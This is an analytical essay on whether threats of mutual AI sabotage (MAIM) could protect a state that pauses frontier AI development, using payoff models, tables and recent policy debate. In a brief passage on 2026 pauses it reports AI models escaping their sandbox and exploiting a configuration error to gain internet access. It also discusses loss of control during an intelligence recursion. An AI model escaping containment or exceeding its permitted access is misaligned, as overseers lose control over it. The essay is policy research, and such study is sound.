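# Would threats of mutual sabotage make a state's AI safety pause stable?

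## What does mutual sabotage have to do with pausing AI?

A safety pause is a state's decision to stop advancing its frontier AI project, the most capable one it has, until that project meets stated safety conditions. A government might halt the training of new models because its evaluators found that the latest one evades their controls, and allow training again only once they can show that it no longer does. Rivals don't have to stop, and one that keeps training shortens the leader's lead, which is the time the rival would need, at its present speed, to reach the leader's current capability. A state with an eight-month lead would still be five months ahead after a three-month pause, but a ten-month pause would put it behind, and a government that did not stop would then have the most advanced AI in the world. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports the view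 of policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by cyber or physical means. Its purpose is to keep one state from acquiring superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, alone. Although MAIM was not designed to protect a state that has paused, the same threat could also do that. If the leader can credibly threaten to disable a rival's project before it reaches superintelligence, the rival cannot use the leader's pause to win, and pausing becomes less risky. This is an extrapolation from MAIM, and it holds only if the threat itself works.

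### The parts of a deterrent threat

Deterring a state means making an action less attractive to it by threatening harm in response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what this requires. The deterring state draws a red line, the activity or capability that should trigger its response. It needs a way to see whether the rival has crossed that line, the means to respond, and enough resolve that the rival believes it would respond despite the consequences for itself. The rival has to care about being harmed, and the threatened harm has to outweigh what it hopes to gain. In the case of AI, the threatened response is a maiming attack, which is any attack that aims to disable or delay a rival's AI project, whether by covert tampering or by missile.

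Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. The classic example is arming an ally so that an invasion of it would go badly, and ruining a rival's AI training run is also denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, such as sanctions that an invader would suffer even after winning. Threatening a rival's ports because it will not stop training is punishment. Drawing on the general literature on deterrence, MIRI adds that credible denial tends to be steadier and less escalatory than punishment, but loses its force if it cannot all but guarantee that the act fails. Sabotage that sets a project back by six weeks, for example, does little to make the project fail.

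### From airstrikes to MAIM

The idea of enforcing an AI pause by force predates MAIM. In March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published an op-ed in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated it, the signatories should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to make large training runs less likely. As MIRI points out, the proposal depends on the assumption that outsiders can monitor and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that interrupting it there would forestall smarter-than-human systems. MAIM depends on much the same assumption.

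Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to avoid framing anything as a conflict between national interests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from that conflict in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their March 2025 paper, they assume that great powers distrust one another and ask what a self-interested state would do if it saw a rival close in on superintelligence. Their answer is that it would sabotage the rival's project or threaten to. Yudkowsky's plan uses force to protect an existing agreement, whereas MAIM starts with the capacity for force and needs no treaty, though agreements may follow.

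Researchers have also continued to propose treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out an agreement that would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe applications. The treaty and sabotage approaches are more similar than their tone suggests. MIRI reads MAIM as a regime in which a state limits AI development at home and threatens sabotage to make its rivals do the same. On that reading, a state in a safety pause has already met the first condition. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves emphasize coercion more, and in their account a state holds back mainly because it fears that others would sabotage its project.

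### The case for MAIM

If a state's rival builds superintelligence and keeps it under control, the rival would have superhuman scientists and engineers to develop weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention sensors that could reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding, and missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Either would weaken other nuclear powers' deterrents. They call the extreme outcome a strategic monopoly, in which one state has complete dominance and can decide the fate of the rest. A promise to use the system peacefully would do little to reassure other states. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia, for example, would take no comfort in such a promise from the United States.

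If the rival loses control of its AI, the most likely cause is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if 10,000 copies of it sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that losing control is "highly likely and the default" in a recursion run at full speed, because nobody can rehearse its later stages without risking disaster and the safeguards on present systems are only partly reliable. An AI that had escaped its makers' control would endanger every other country, including allies.

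The argument is a dilemma that holds even if the watching state doesn't know which of the two outcomes is coming, but that state must believe the project will advance fast and far. Recursive self-improvement that stalls is a much smaller threat, although Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a case in which an American project stays under control and produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

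The same stakes make pausing hard. If officials think falling behind means subjugation, they may accept a double-digit percent chance of losing control of AI to avoid it. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

The watching state's options form an escalation ladder, a list of responses ordered from least to most severe. The lowest rung is espionage, which includes reading a developer's workplace messages and breaking into its staff's phones. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or with model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system), or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that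 damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Overt cyberattacks are a rung higher. They disrupt a datacenter's cooling or a nearby power plant, and the victim can see the attack. Then come kinetic attacks, which are physical strikes on datacenters or their power supply, and which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The top rung is broader hostilities, including attacks on many datacenters at once and threats against assets unrelated to AI. MIRI observes that by this point denial has gradually become punishment.

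An escalation ladder gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to know the steps in advance, so that neither misreads a maiming attack and escalates needlessly. They say they are describing a dynamic they expect in any case and suggesting ways to stabilize it, not advocating attacks on anyone's AI facilities.

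*Superintelligence Strategy*'s boldest claim is that nobody has to build this regime, because it is the default. The paper argues that spying on an AI project and sabotaging it are relatively easy, while burying, dispersing or better securing the project is slow and expensive. A state that seeks an AI monopoly must therefore assume that its rivals will disable the project before it is finished, and states only have to recognise their situation. However, the paper and its companion op-ed are inconsistent about whether the regime exists yet. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In an appendix, it is a dynamic that "may soon exist", and in the op-ed, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same authors expect that it "will become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility.

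The weaker version is easier to defend. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps no project has come close enough to a red line to provoke them, or perhaps governments do not yet think in these terms. AI projects may well be vulnerable to sabotage today, but that deters a racing state only if it expects to be sabotaged.

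### MAIM and mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first because the other could still strike back. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty to limit anti-ballistic missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their largest datacenters. They say MAIM does not replace MAD but is a further vulnerability that the same powers share.

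MAIM differs from MAD in timing, though. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack. Retaliation undoes none of the damage, but the threat of it deters because it would be ruinous. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival gained superintelligence, since a rival that already controlled one might be beyond punishing. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and call this preemption. In stricter usage, a preemptive attack forestalls an imminent assault, while a preventive attack stops a rival from gaining power later. Most maiming attacks would be better described as preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja can call them preemptive because they think states would regard a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

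Hendrycks and Khoja also use this difference in timing to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who had objected that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks. They reply that MAIM needs neither, because the prospect of a wrecked project is a deterrent whether or not the victim could identify the attacker. This seems right about deterrence by denial. But under MAD a state responds to a nuclear strike, which nobody would overlook. A state that means to act before superintelligence exists has to judge from outside how far a foreign laboratory has got, may be unable to see the red line, and must then attack a country that has not attacked anyone.

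MAIM also has to meet a lower standard than MAD, which has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM only has to hold off destabilising development for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. That shorter period is no great drawback for someone who wants to protect a pause of months.

### A rejected moratorium and an expected delay

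Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, doubt that moratoria would work, and anyone hoping to use MAIM to make a pause safer has to address their objections. They consider a scheme in which the major powers agree to stop once tests reveal a hazardous capability, such as hacking or autonomous operation. Because militaries want precisely those capabilities, they find it implausible that the powers would all hold back. They also argue that no one can verify compliance, so each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on, leaving the treaty "toothless". Without the threat of force, they write, states will renege and some will pursue a recursion. They recommend a course between unrestricted acceleration and a policy they label "Pause AI", and they describe its measures as ones that "do not halt but stabilize progress".

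Yet the outcome they expect looks much like a pause. They think threats of mutual sabotage may produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and cuts off many of the paths to a loss of control. They do not want the stalemate to last for decades. After a period of economic growth and détente, states might run a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. If the standoff ends that way, it will have worked as a collective safety pause that states entered out of fear of each other and left when they had conditions they could accept.

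By September 2025 the gap had narrowed further. Hendrycks and Khoja objected to unenforced pauses, writing that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept voluntary halts without a robust way to detect and block violations. They presented MAIM's escalation ladders and inspections as support for agreements that states could enforce.

A leader who stops alone is in a different position from the parties to such a stalemate. The threat of sabotage deters rivals mainly near the red line, and Hendrycks and colleagues' main candidate for that line is the intelligence recursion. Short of it, they urge states to compete by making their own chips and drones and using AI in their armed forces. A rival could therefore catch up with the leader without doing anything that would invite sabotage under MAIM as they describe it. Whether the threat protects a pause depends a good deal on how far below the line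 the leader has stopped.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer but not a state, paused training over safety concerns. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to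 The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A pause of that length would use up little of a lead of several months, but a state that waited until harder safety problems were solved might have to stop for far longer.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further and called on developers to slow down together. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he argued that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and asked for common standards among democratic governments and negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

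President Trump downplayed calls to slow AI development. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports those remarks and an interview in which House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies that they could slow down on their own without anyone's permission.

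Johnson's objection is a plain statement of the leader's problem, and a believable threat to hold China back would partly answer it. Trump's position would be harder to change this way. He had also called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world, and a president who sees no danger has no reason to pause, however safe a sabotage threat might make pausing.

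## What would a sabotage threat change for a leader who pauses?

A president who sees no danger in AI might still halt a project if he expected a rival to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers the state's AI project too risky, even if its own officials disagree. That rival could be further behind than the runner-up. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete.

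Besides making the leader fear for its own project, threats of sabotage could support a pause in two other ways. First, a rival that expects to be attacked for crossing the red line may decide not to cross it, and then it cannot get past a leader who stopped at the same point. Second, if the rival crosses anyway, the leader can sabotage the rival's project, and each month the rival is delayed gives the leader's researchers another month to work on the problem that led to the pause.

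A state could experience some of these effects without the others. A leader that had hardened its own datacenters and could still disable the rival's would be able to pause safely, but would face no pressure to do so. If its own project were vulnerable to sabotage and it couldn't disable the rival's, it would be under pressure to stop but would have no protection after stopping.

A government that pauses under threat also has to justify the decision at home. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that opponents could portray negotiating with China under threat as weakness or as giving in to blackmail. A safety pause offers a way around this criticism. Delaney suggests that the United States could back down while citing its own safety concerns.

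Delaney puts the chance of such an outcome at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. This estimate covers China restraining a leading United States. A leader that wants sabotage threats to protect its pause also needs its own threats to restrain its rival, and Delaney says only that similar dynamics could apply with the roles swapped.

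### What the lone pauser stands to lose

The leader's problem can also be described as a simple game. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out how advocates of racing see the choice facing two powers that could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain. Each power gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the ranking of these payoffs matters. On this view, each power does better by racing, whatever the other does.

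Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this overrates racing. They argue that racing makes catastrophes more likely, and that a lone racer might not end up dominant, partly because rivals could steal its models or sabotage its datacenters. They revise the payoffs to 3 for racing alone and 1 each if both race. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a power whose opponent holds back now gets 3 whether or not it races.

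That is true in the strict sense, but on the revised figures racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the opponent races (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no opponent is certain to race, and that a state's own restraint makes its opponent less likely to race. A leader who isn't persuaded needs the payoff for pausing alone to rise above 0. Deterring or delaying the rival would raise that payoff. Sabotage aimed at the leader's own project only makes racing less attractive.

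### A twelve-month pause

To illustrate the possible size of each effect, suppose the leader is six months ahead when it stops at the red line and pauses for twelve months, while the rival keeps developing at the leader's earlier pace. If nobody opposes it, the rival reaches the line after six months and finishes the year six months ahead.

If the threat works, the rival waits at the line for the second half of the year, and the two are level when the pause ends. If the threat fails and the leader attacks as soon as the rival crosses, a three-month disruption leaves the rival three months ahead. If the attack has a 50% chance of success, the rival's expected lead is 4.5 months, the average of three months if the attack succeeds and six if it fails. A disruption of six months or more holds the rival at the line until the pause ends. Delaney also uses six months as the threshold for successful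 sabotage.

Two successful attacks that each caused a three-month delay would have the same effect. If the leader could try only twice, with an even chance each time, it would have a one-in-four chance of succeeding both times. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, question whether repeated sabotage is viable, because the attacker uses up its methods while the victim strengthens its defences. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild a destroyed datacenter or move its training elsewhere, so even a successful attack might delay it less than the attacker hoped.

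The attack also has to come early, because halting a project does not necessarily undo the progress it has made. If the leader took two months to notice that the rival had crossed the line, even an attack that completely stopped the rival's project for the rest of the year would leave the rival two months past it.

The danger to the leader's own project also reduces what the leader gives up by pausing. Suppose the leader would still be six months ahead after a year if it carried on and the rival followed it across the line. Without any threats, pausing for that year would leave it six months behind instead, a loss of twelve months of relative position. If it can deter the rival during the pause, the loss falls to six months. If carrying on would also bring an even chance of an attack that set the leader back by six months, its expected lead after a year of racing would be three months, so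 it would give up only three months by pausing.

The table varies the length of the pause and keeps the other assumptions the same. It shows the rival's position relative to the leader, in months, when the pause ends. A positive number means the rival is ahead.

| Length of pause | No threat | Attack costs the rival 3 months | Attack has a 50% chance of costing it 3 months | Threat deters the rival |
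|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | +3 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 12 months | +6 | +3 | +4.5 | 0 |
| 24 months | +18 | +15 | +16.5 | 0 |

If the leader is six months ahead, the threat changes nothing for the first six months of a pause, because the rival has not yet reached the line. A leader who pauses for less time than its lead therefore doesn't need the threat. Actual attacks help most when the pause is slightly longer than the lead. For a nine-month pause, one attack that delays the rival by three months is enough, but a two-year pause would need six such attacks.

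A sabotage threat that deters the rival would probably weaken over a pause of several years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence can slow AI progress but not stop it for good, because algorithms and hardware can keep improving without any large cluster of chips for an attacker to hit. Eventually a developer could pass today's frontier without a big datacenter. A one-year pause might end before that mattered much. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, think the world may need a moratorium lasting decades, which would be far more vulnerable to this progress.

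However, nothing in the last column restores the leader's lead. Even perfect deterrence lets the rival catch up as far as the line, so the leader trades the risk of being overtaken for the near-certainty of losing its lead.

### Moving the line

In the scenario so far, the leader stops exactly at the red line, but a safety problem could appear well before that, as one did at OpenAI in 2026.

Let L be the lead, P the length of the pause and G the number of months of development between the leader's stopping point and the red line. If the pause outlasts the lead, a rival that the threat fully deters from crossing the red line still ends up ahead by P − L or G, whichever is smaller. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month pause, the rival finishes three months ahead if the red line is three months beyond the leader's stopping point. If the line is six or more months beyond it, the rival finishes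 six months ahead and the threat never slows it down.

A lower line would protect the lead better. Stopping the rival three months short of the leader's level would preserve three months of the lead, and stopping it where it stands today would preserve all six. But the leader would be forbidding work it had already done, so under mutual threats its own project would be a target too. The leader would also have to attack ordinary development, which MAIM's proponents want states to tolerate. Barnett and Scher mention that making other countries halt first might be politically easier for the United States than halting first itself, but this would take much more coercion than holding everyone to the same limit.

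It makes sense to draw the line at a recursion because a month of development may bring far more progress once one begins. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability once AI systems were doing the research. At Hendrycks and colleagues' tenfold speed-up, a rival would make two and a half years of progress at today's pace in the first three months of a recursion, and five years' worth in six months if unopposed. An attack that cuts the rival's advantage from six months to three would therefore still leave the leader in serious trouble, whereas a threat that keeps the rival from starting would be very valuable.

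### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates of the American lead over China are indirect. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney wrote that China was only about six months behind, but they did not explain how they reached that number.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what models can do. The comparison is between open and closed models, but it is relevant to China because many of the strongest open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.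 Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap widely, so a difference of a month or two means little.

Epoch's method also looks backwards. It measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but someone planning a pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. These are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. Moonshot's Kimi models gained 6 points between early November 2025 and late April 2026. At that rate, they would need about seven months to gain another 8 points, rather than the four months Epoch's method gives.

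The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a similar comparison for cyber tasks only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

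More recent results are at the upper end of that range. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, the best open model on cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch found that open models lagged by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built furniture. Progress has been uneven across Chinese developers. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

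A lead of four to seven months is therefore a reasonable working range, though these comparisons mostly cover released models. A company that kept its best system private would be further ahead than they suggest. The rival in the example would catch up a third of the way through a year-long pause if it started four months behind, and a little after the halfway point if it started seven months behind.

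The leader could also lose its lead much faster. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. If China stole the leader's best model on the first day of the pause and could develop it as quickly as the leader would have, the lead would be gone at once, and the threat would have to hold for all twelve months instead of the last six. Delaney doubts that a stolen model would be enough by itself, because China has fewer chips to run it on.

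### Is the lead worth keeping?

Barnett and Scher write that if the United States has a large enough lead, it could begin by pausing alone and use the time to negotiate an international halt and build the means of verifying one. Pausing first would also mean giving up some of that lead, which would make it a credible signal that the United States took the danger seriously. If the lead is small, China has to be part of the pause from the start. Half a year is a short time to negotiate an international halt, but if a threat of sabotage kept the rival from crossing the line, the talks could continue after the rival had caught up.

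The leader can use up its lead only once, though. If a second safety problem appeared a month after it resumed, pausing again would put it behind from the first day, and only the threat of sabotage would protect it. That threat might also be weaker by then. To the extent that the leader's ability to sabotage a datacenter depends on having better hacking AI than the defender, it would lose that ability as its rival caught up.

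Still, a rival can draw level without the leader losing. Delaney stresses that the danger to a state comes from the gap in capability, and that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival would not automatically bring supremacy. He also thinks that an outcome in which both countries survive as major powers could satisfy most American objectives. Letting a rival draw level would give it one less reason to sabotage the leader, since, as the comment defending MAIM points out, states have less reason to attack each other's projects if they are confident that the gap will stay small.

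### A paused state as a target

Rivals may not believe that a paused leader is out of the race, though the example treats it that way. A paused state still has its chips, its researchers and the weights of its best model, and it could restart without telling anyone. OpenAI waited about three weeks to announce that it had resumed training.

Barnett and Scher discuss breakout time, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Mutual threats keep the peace only if rivals can detect a breakout and respond within that time. A large stock of idle chips shortens breakout time. So does having an AI system that can automate AI research, which could make it very short even with limited computing power.

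If a leader pauses at the edge of a recursion, its best model is close to being able to do AI research itself, so rivals would have good reason to keep their cyberweapons ready. Pausing earlier would alarm them less, but it would also leave the leader further from the red line, and a rival could then get further ahead of it without provoking an attack.

Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might have to dismantle datacenters and chip factories to reassure others, much as the parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty destroyed existing warships. Countries might also have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher admit that verifying this looks difficult. A model is a set of files and is easier to hide than a battleship, so a state could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. The leader would also lose time by reassuring others.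 If it went back to a model three months behind its best, a rival waiting at the line would finish the pause three months ahead of it.

Continued threats would also make the pause harder to end. A rival would fear a superintelligence even if the leader fully controlled it, so a leader that had met the safety conditions would still face the same threat of sabotage. In practice, it would need its rivals' consent to resume.

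Delaney is fairly hopeful that China would accept limits in return. He argues that if China were worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects, it would probably also be willing to restrain its own. Attacking while racing ahead would probably provoke the United States to escalate. But he warns that without good verification, each side would be under pressure to break out first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that rivals could distinguish a dangerous project from datacenters that serve consumers. A leader that really had paused would have good reason to agree to inspections, since its datacenters would still be serving customers and a nervous rival might not be able to tell from outside that it had stopped.

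## How likely must sabotage be before a rival holds back?

Inspections can reassure a rival that the leader has stopped, but they do not prevent the rival from continuing. When its own project reaches the red line, its government has to choose between crossing and halting. Suppose the rival would gain G by crossing successfully, lose C if the leader's sabotage worked, and lose L by halting, all measured from its position on the day it decides. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader attacks and the attack succeeds.

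On average, crossing is worth (1 − p)G − pC to the rival, and halting is worth −L. It does better to hold back when

−L > (1 − p)G − pC,

which rearranges to

p > (G + L) / (G + C).

Suppose the rival's payoff is 10 if it succeeds, −3 if it is successfully attacked and 0 if it halts. Then p, the probability of a successful attack, has to exceed 10/13, or about 0.77, before the rival does better by halting, so even a threat that worked three times out of four would not be enough.

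Few threats are that reliable, because the leader has to notice that the rival has crossed the line, decide to attack, and succeed. If each step is 80% likely once the previous one has happened, p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. To reach 0.77, each step would have to be about 92% likely. The leader might not notice a recursion, because it takes place inside buildings the leader cannot enter. The leader might also be afraid to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to prevent a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

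By Delaney's estimates, the chance that China would both feel threatened by an American project and succeed in delaying it is lower still, at 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6).

With p at 0.51, a rival that crossed the line would be 3.3 better off on average than one that halted. If the leader could not make its attack more likely to succeed, it would have to raise the harm to the rival above 9.5, which is almost as much as the prize is worth.

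Since p is the rival's estimate, even excellent secret cyberweapons don't deter the rival until it learns they exist. Revealing them would help the rival defend itself, which would reduce p again.

### What if halting costs as much as sabotage?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a passage by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation. The three argue that halting AI development would harm a state essentially as much as a maiming attack, because either way it loses its AI programme. MIRI also doubts that a maiming attack would harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

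If L equals C, the required p is 1. The worst that can happen to a rival that races is then what halting would do to it for certain, so it should race if it has any chance of escaping sabotage. Writing the condition in terms of odds makes the problem easier to see:

p / (1 − p) > (G + L) / (C − L).

The leader's leverage comes entirely from C − L, the harm an attack does beyond the harm of halting. If C − L is close to zero, only near-certain sabotage will deter the rival.

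The objection is strongest if halting means giving up AI development altogether. Under MAIM, a rival would only have to stop short of a recursion, so it would keep its datacenters, researchers and existing models. A missile strike would destroy some of those assets, so C would be well above L. Covert tampering is less likely to start a war, but if it spoiled only one training run, it might hurt the rival little more than a voluntary delay would, so it would be a weaker deterrent than a missile strike.

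### From denial to punishment

The leader can widen the gap between C and L by threatening harm that has nothing to do with the rival's AI project. If C rises to 30 and L is 3, p only has to exceed 13/40, or about 0.33. An 80% chance of success at each of the three steps would then be more than enough, and even 70% at each would do. A state that doubts it can stop a project will therefore be drawn from denial towards punishment.

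MIRI illustrates deterrence with the American position on Taiwan, which combines possible military intervention with severe economic consequences, so that Beijing would lose more than it gained by attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja give a more extreme example. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no one has yet taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. If C were 1,000 and halting involved no loss, a rival hoping to gain 10 would hold back once p passed 0.01.

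The table shows that how likely sabotage must be before a rival holds back depends heavily on the size of the prize and the punishment. The last column gives the chance each of the three steps would need to reach that likelihood if all three were equally likely.

| Rival's situation | G | C | L | p must exceed | Each step must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting is free | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.77 | 92% |
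| Halting costs as much as sabotage | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Impossible |
| Halting is free, but the prize is ten times larger | 100 | 3 | 0 | 0.97 | 99% |
| Heavy punishment | 10 | 30 | 3 | 0.33 | 69% |
| Heavy punishment and the larger prize | 100 | 30 | 3 | 0.79 | 93% |
| Rival sees little to gain | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 63% |

With a prize of 100, the threat of sabotage must be more reliable than in the original example to deter a rival, even if the punishment is heavy. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because its case for sabotage depends on superintelligence being an enormous prize.

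Raising C is also likely to reduce p. A leader may be fairly willing to corrupt a training run but much less willing to bomb a port, since the rival could bomb one in return. If the heavier threat cut the leader's willingness from 80% to 40%, p would fall from 0.51 to 0.26, below the 0.33 needed to deter the rival. Willingness would have to stay above about 51% to keep p high enough.

A state might be that willing if it thought the alternative was worse than war. In the argument for MAIM that Wildeford and Delaney describe and then criticise, China would risk war rather than let the United States dominate it, while the United States would rather concede some AI development than fight China. C is then the harm from a war, and L is the concession. To protect an American pause, the United States would have to be the one willing to risk war, and China the one that would rather concede.

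### How the leader's own pause affects the rival

If the leader carries on, a rival that halts may leave it to build superintelligence alone, which would be extremely bad for the rival whatever happened to its own programme. If the leader has paused too, a rival that halts gives up a chance to pull ahead but does not hand the leader a victory. A pause could therefore reduce L a great deal, provided the rival believed that the leader would not suddenly restart.

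Unfortunately, the pause also changes C and G. A rival has less to fear from sabotage, because the leader is not expected to race ahead while the rival's project is disabled. The rival also has more to gain by racing, since it would have no competition.

Suppose that before the pause, the rival's payoff is 10 for winning, −6 for halting or losing the race, and −8 for being sabotaged. If it escapes sabotage, it has a 30% chance of beating the leader, so an undisturbed race is worth −1.2 on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6). The rival then holds back only if the probability of sabotage, p, exceeds 4.8/6.8, or about 0.71. Suppose that after the leader pauses, the payoff is −1 for halting and −3 for being sabotaged, and an undisturbed rival is sure to win. Now p has to exceed 11/13, or about 0.85.

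With these invented figures, the leader's pause makes the rival harder to deter, even though it reduces L from 6 to 1. The pause would make deterrence easier only if the rival's chance of winning was already above 69% before the pause. A rival that is well behind has little hope of beating an active leader, so a pause may tempt it more than it reassures it.

Besides threatening sabotage, the leader could try to make restraint more attractive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), attributes the race to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and proposes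 making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If states expected to withstand a rival's head start, both G and L would be smaller. Cutting G from 10 to 3 in the original example would lower the required p from 0.77 to 0.5. However, resilience that also protected AI projects against sabotage would reduce p itself.

The rival may not see such a large prize. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking a race. A government that put G at 1 would be fairly easy to deter, as the last row of the table shows. But loud threats of sabotage might lead it to value the prize more, by suggesting that American officials thought the prize was worth fighting over.

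### If the rival races anyway

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND objection by arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a race. They suppose that a rival is determined to build superintelligence no matter what. If other states reserve their most severe threats for especially risky methods, such as a recursion, the rival has a reason to choose a safer method. It may also have to spend heavily on hardening its project, which leaves less for research. If it hardens the project while refusing to negotiate, it reveals its intentions, and other states can then consider sterner measures.

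The first part of this reply is convincing, because it takes a weaker threat to make a rival switch methods than to make it stop. In the original example, with p at 0.51, crossing the line was worth 3.3 on average. The rival would switch to any method that was safe from attack and worth more than 3.3, even if that was far less than the full prize of 10.

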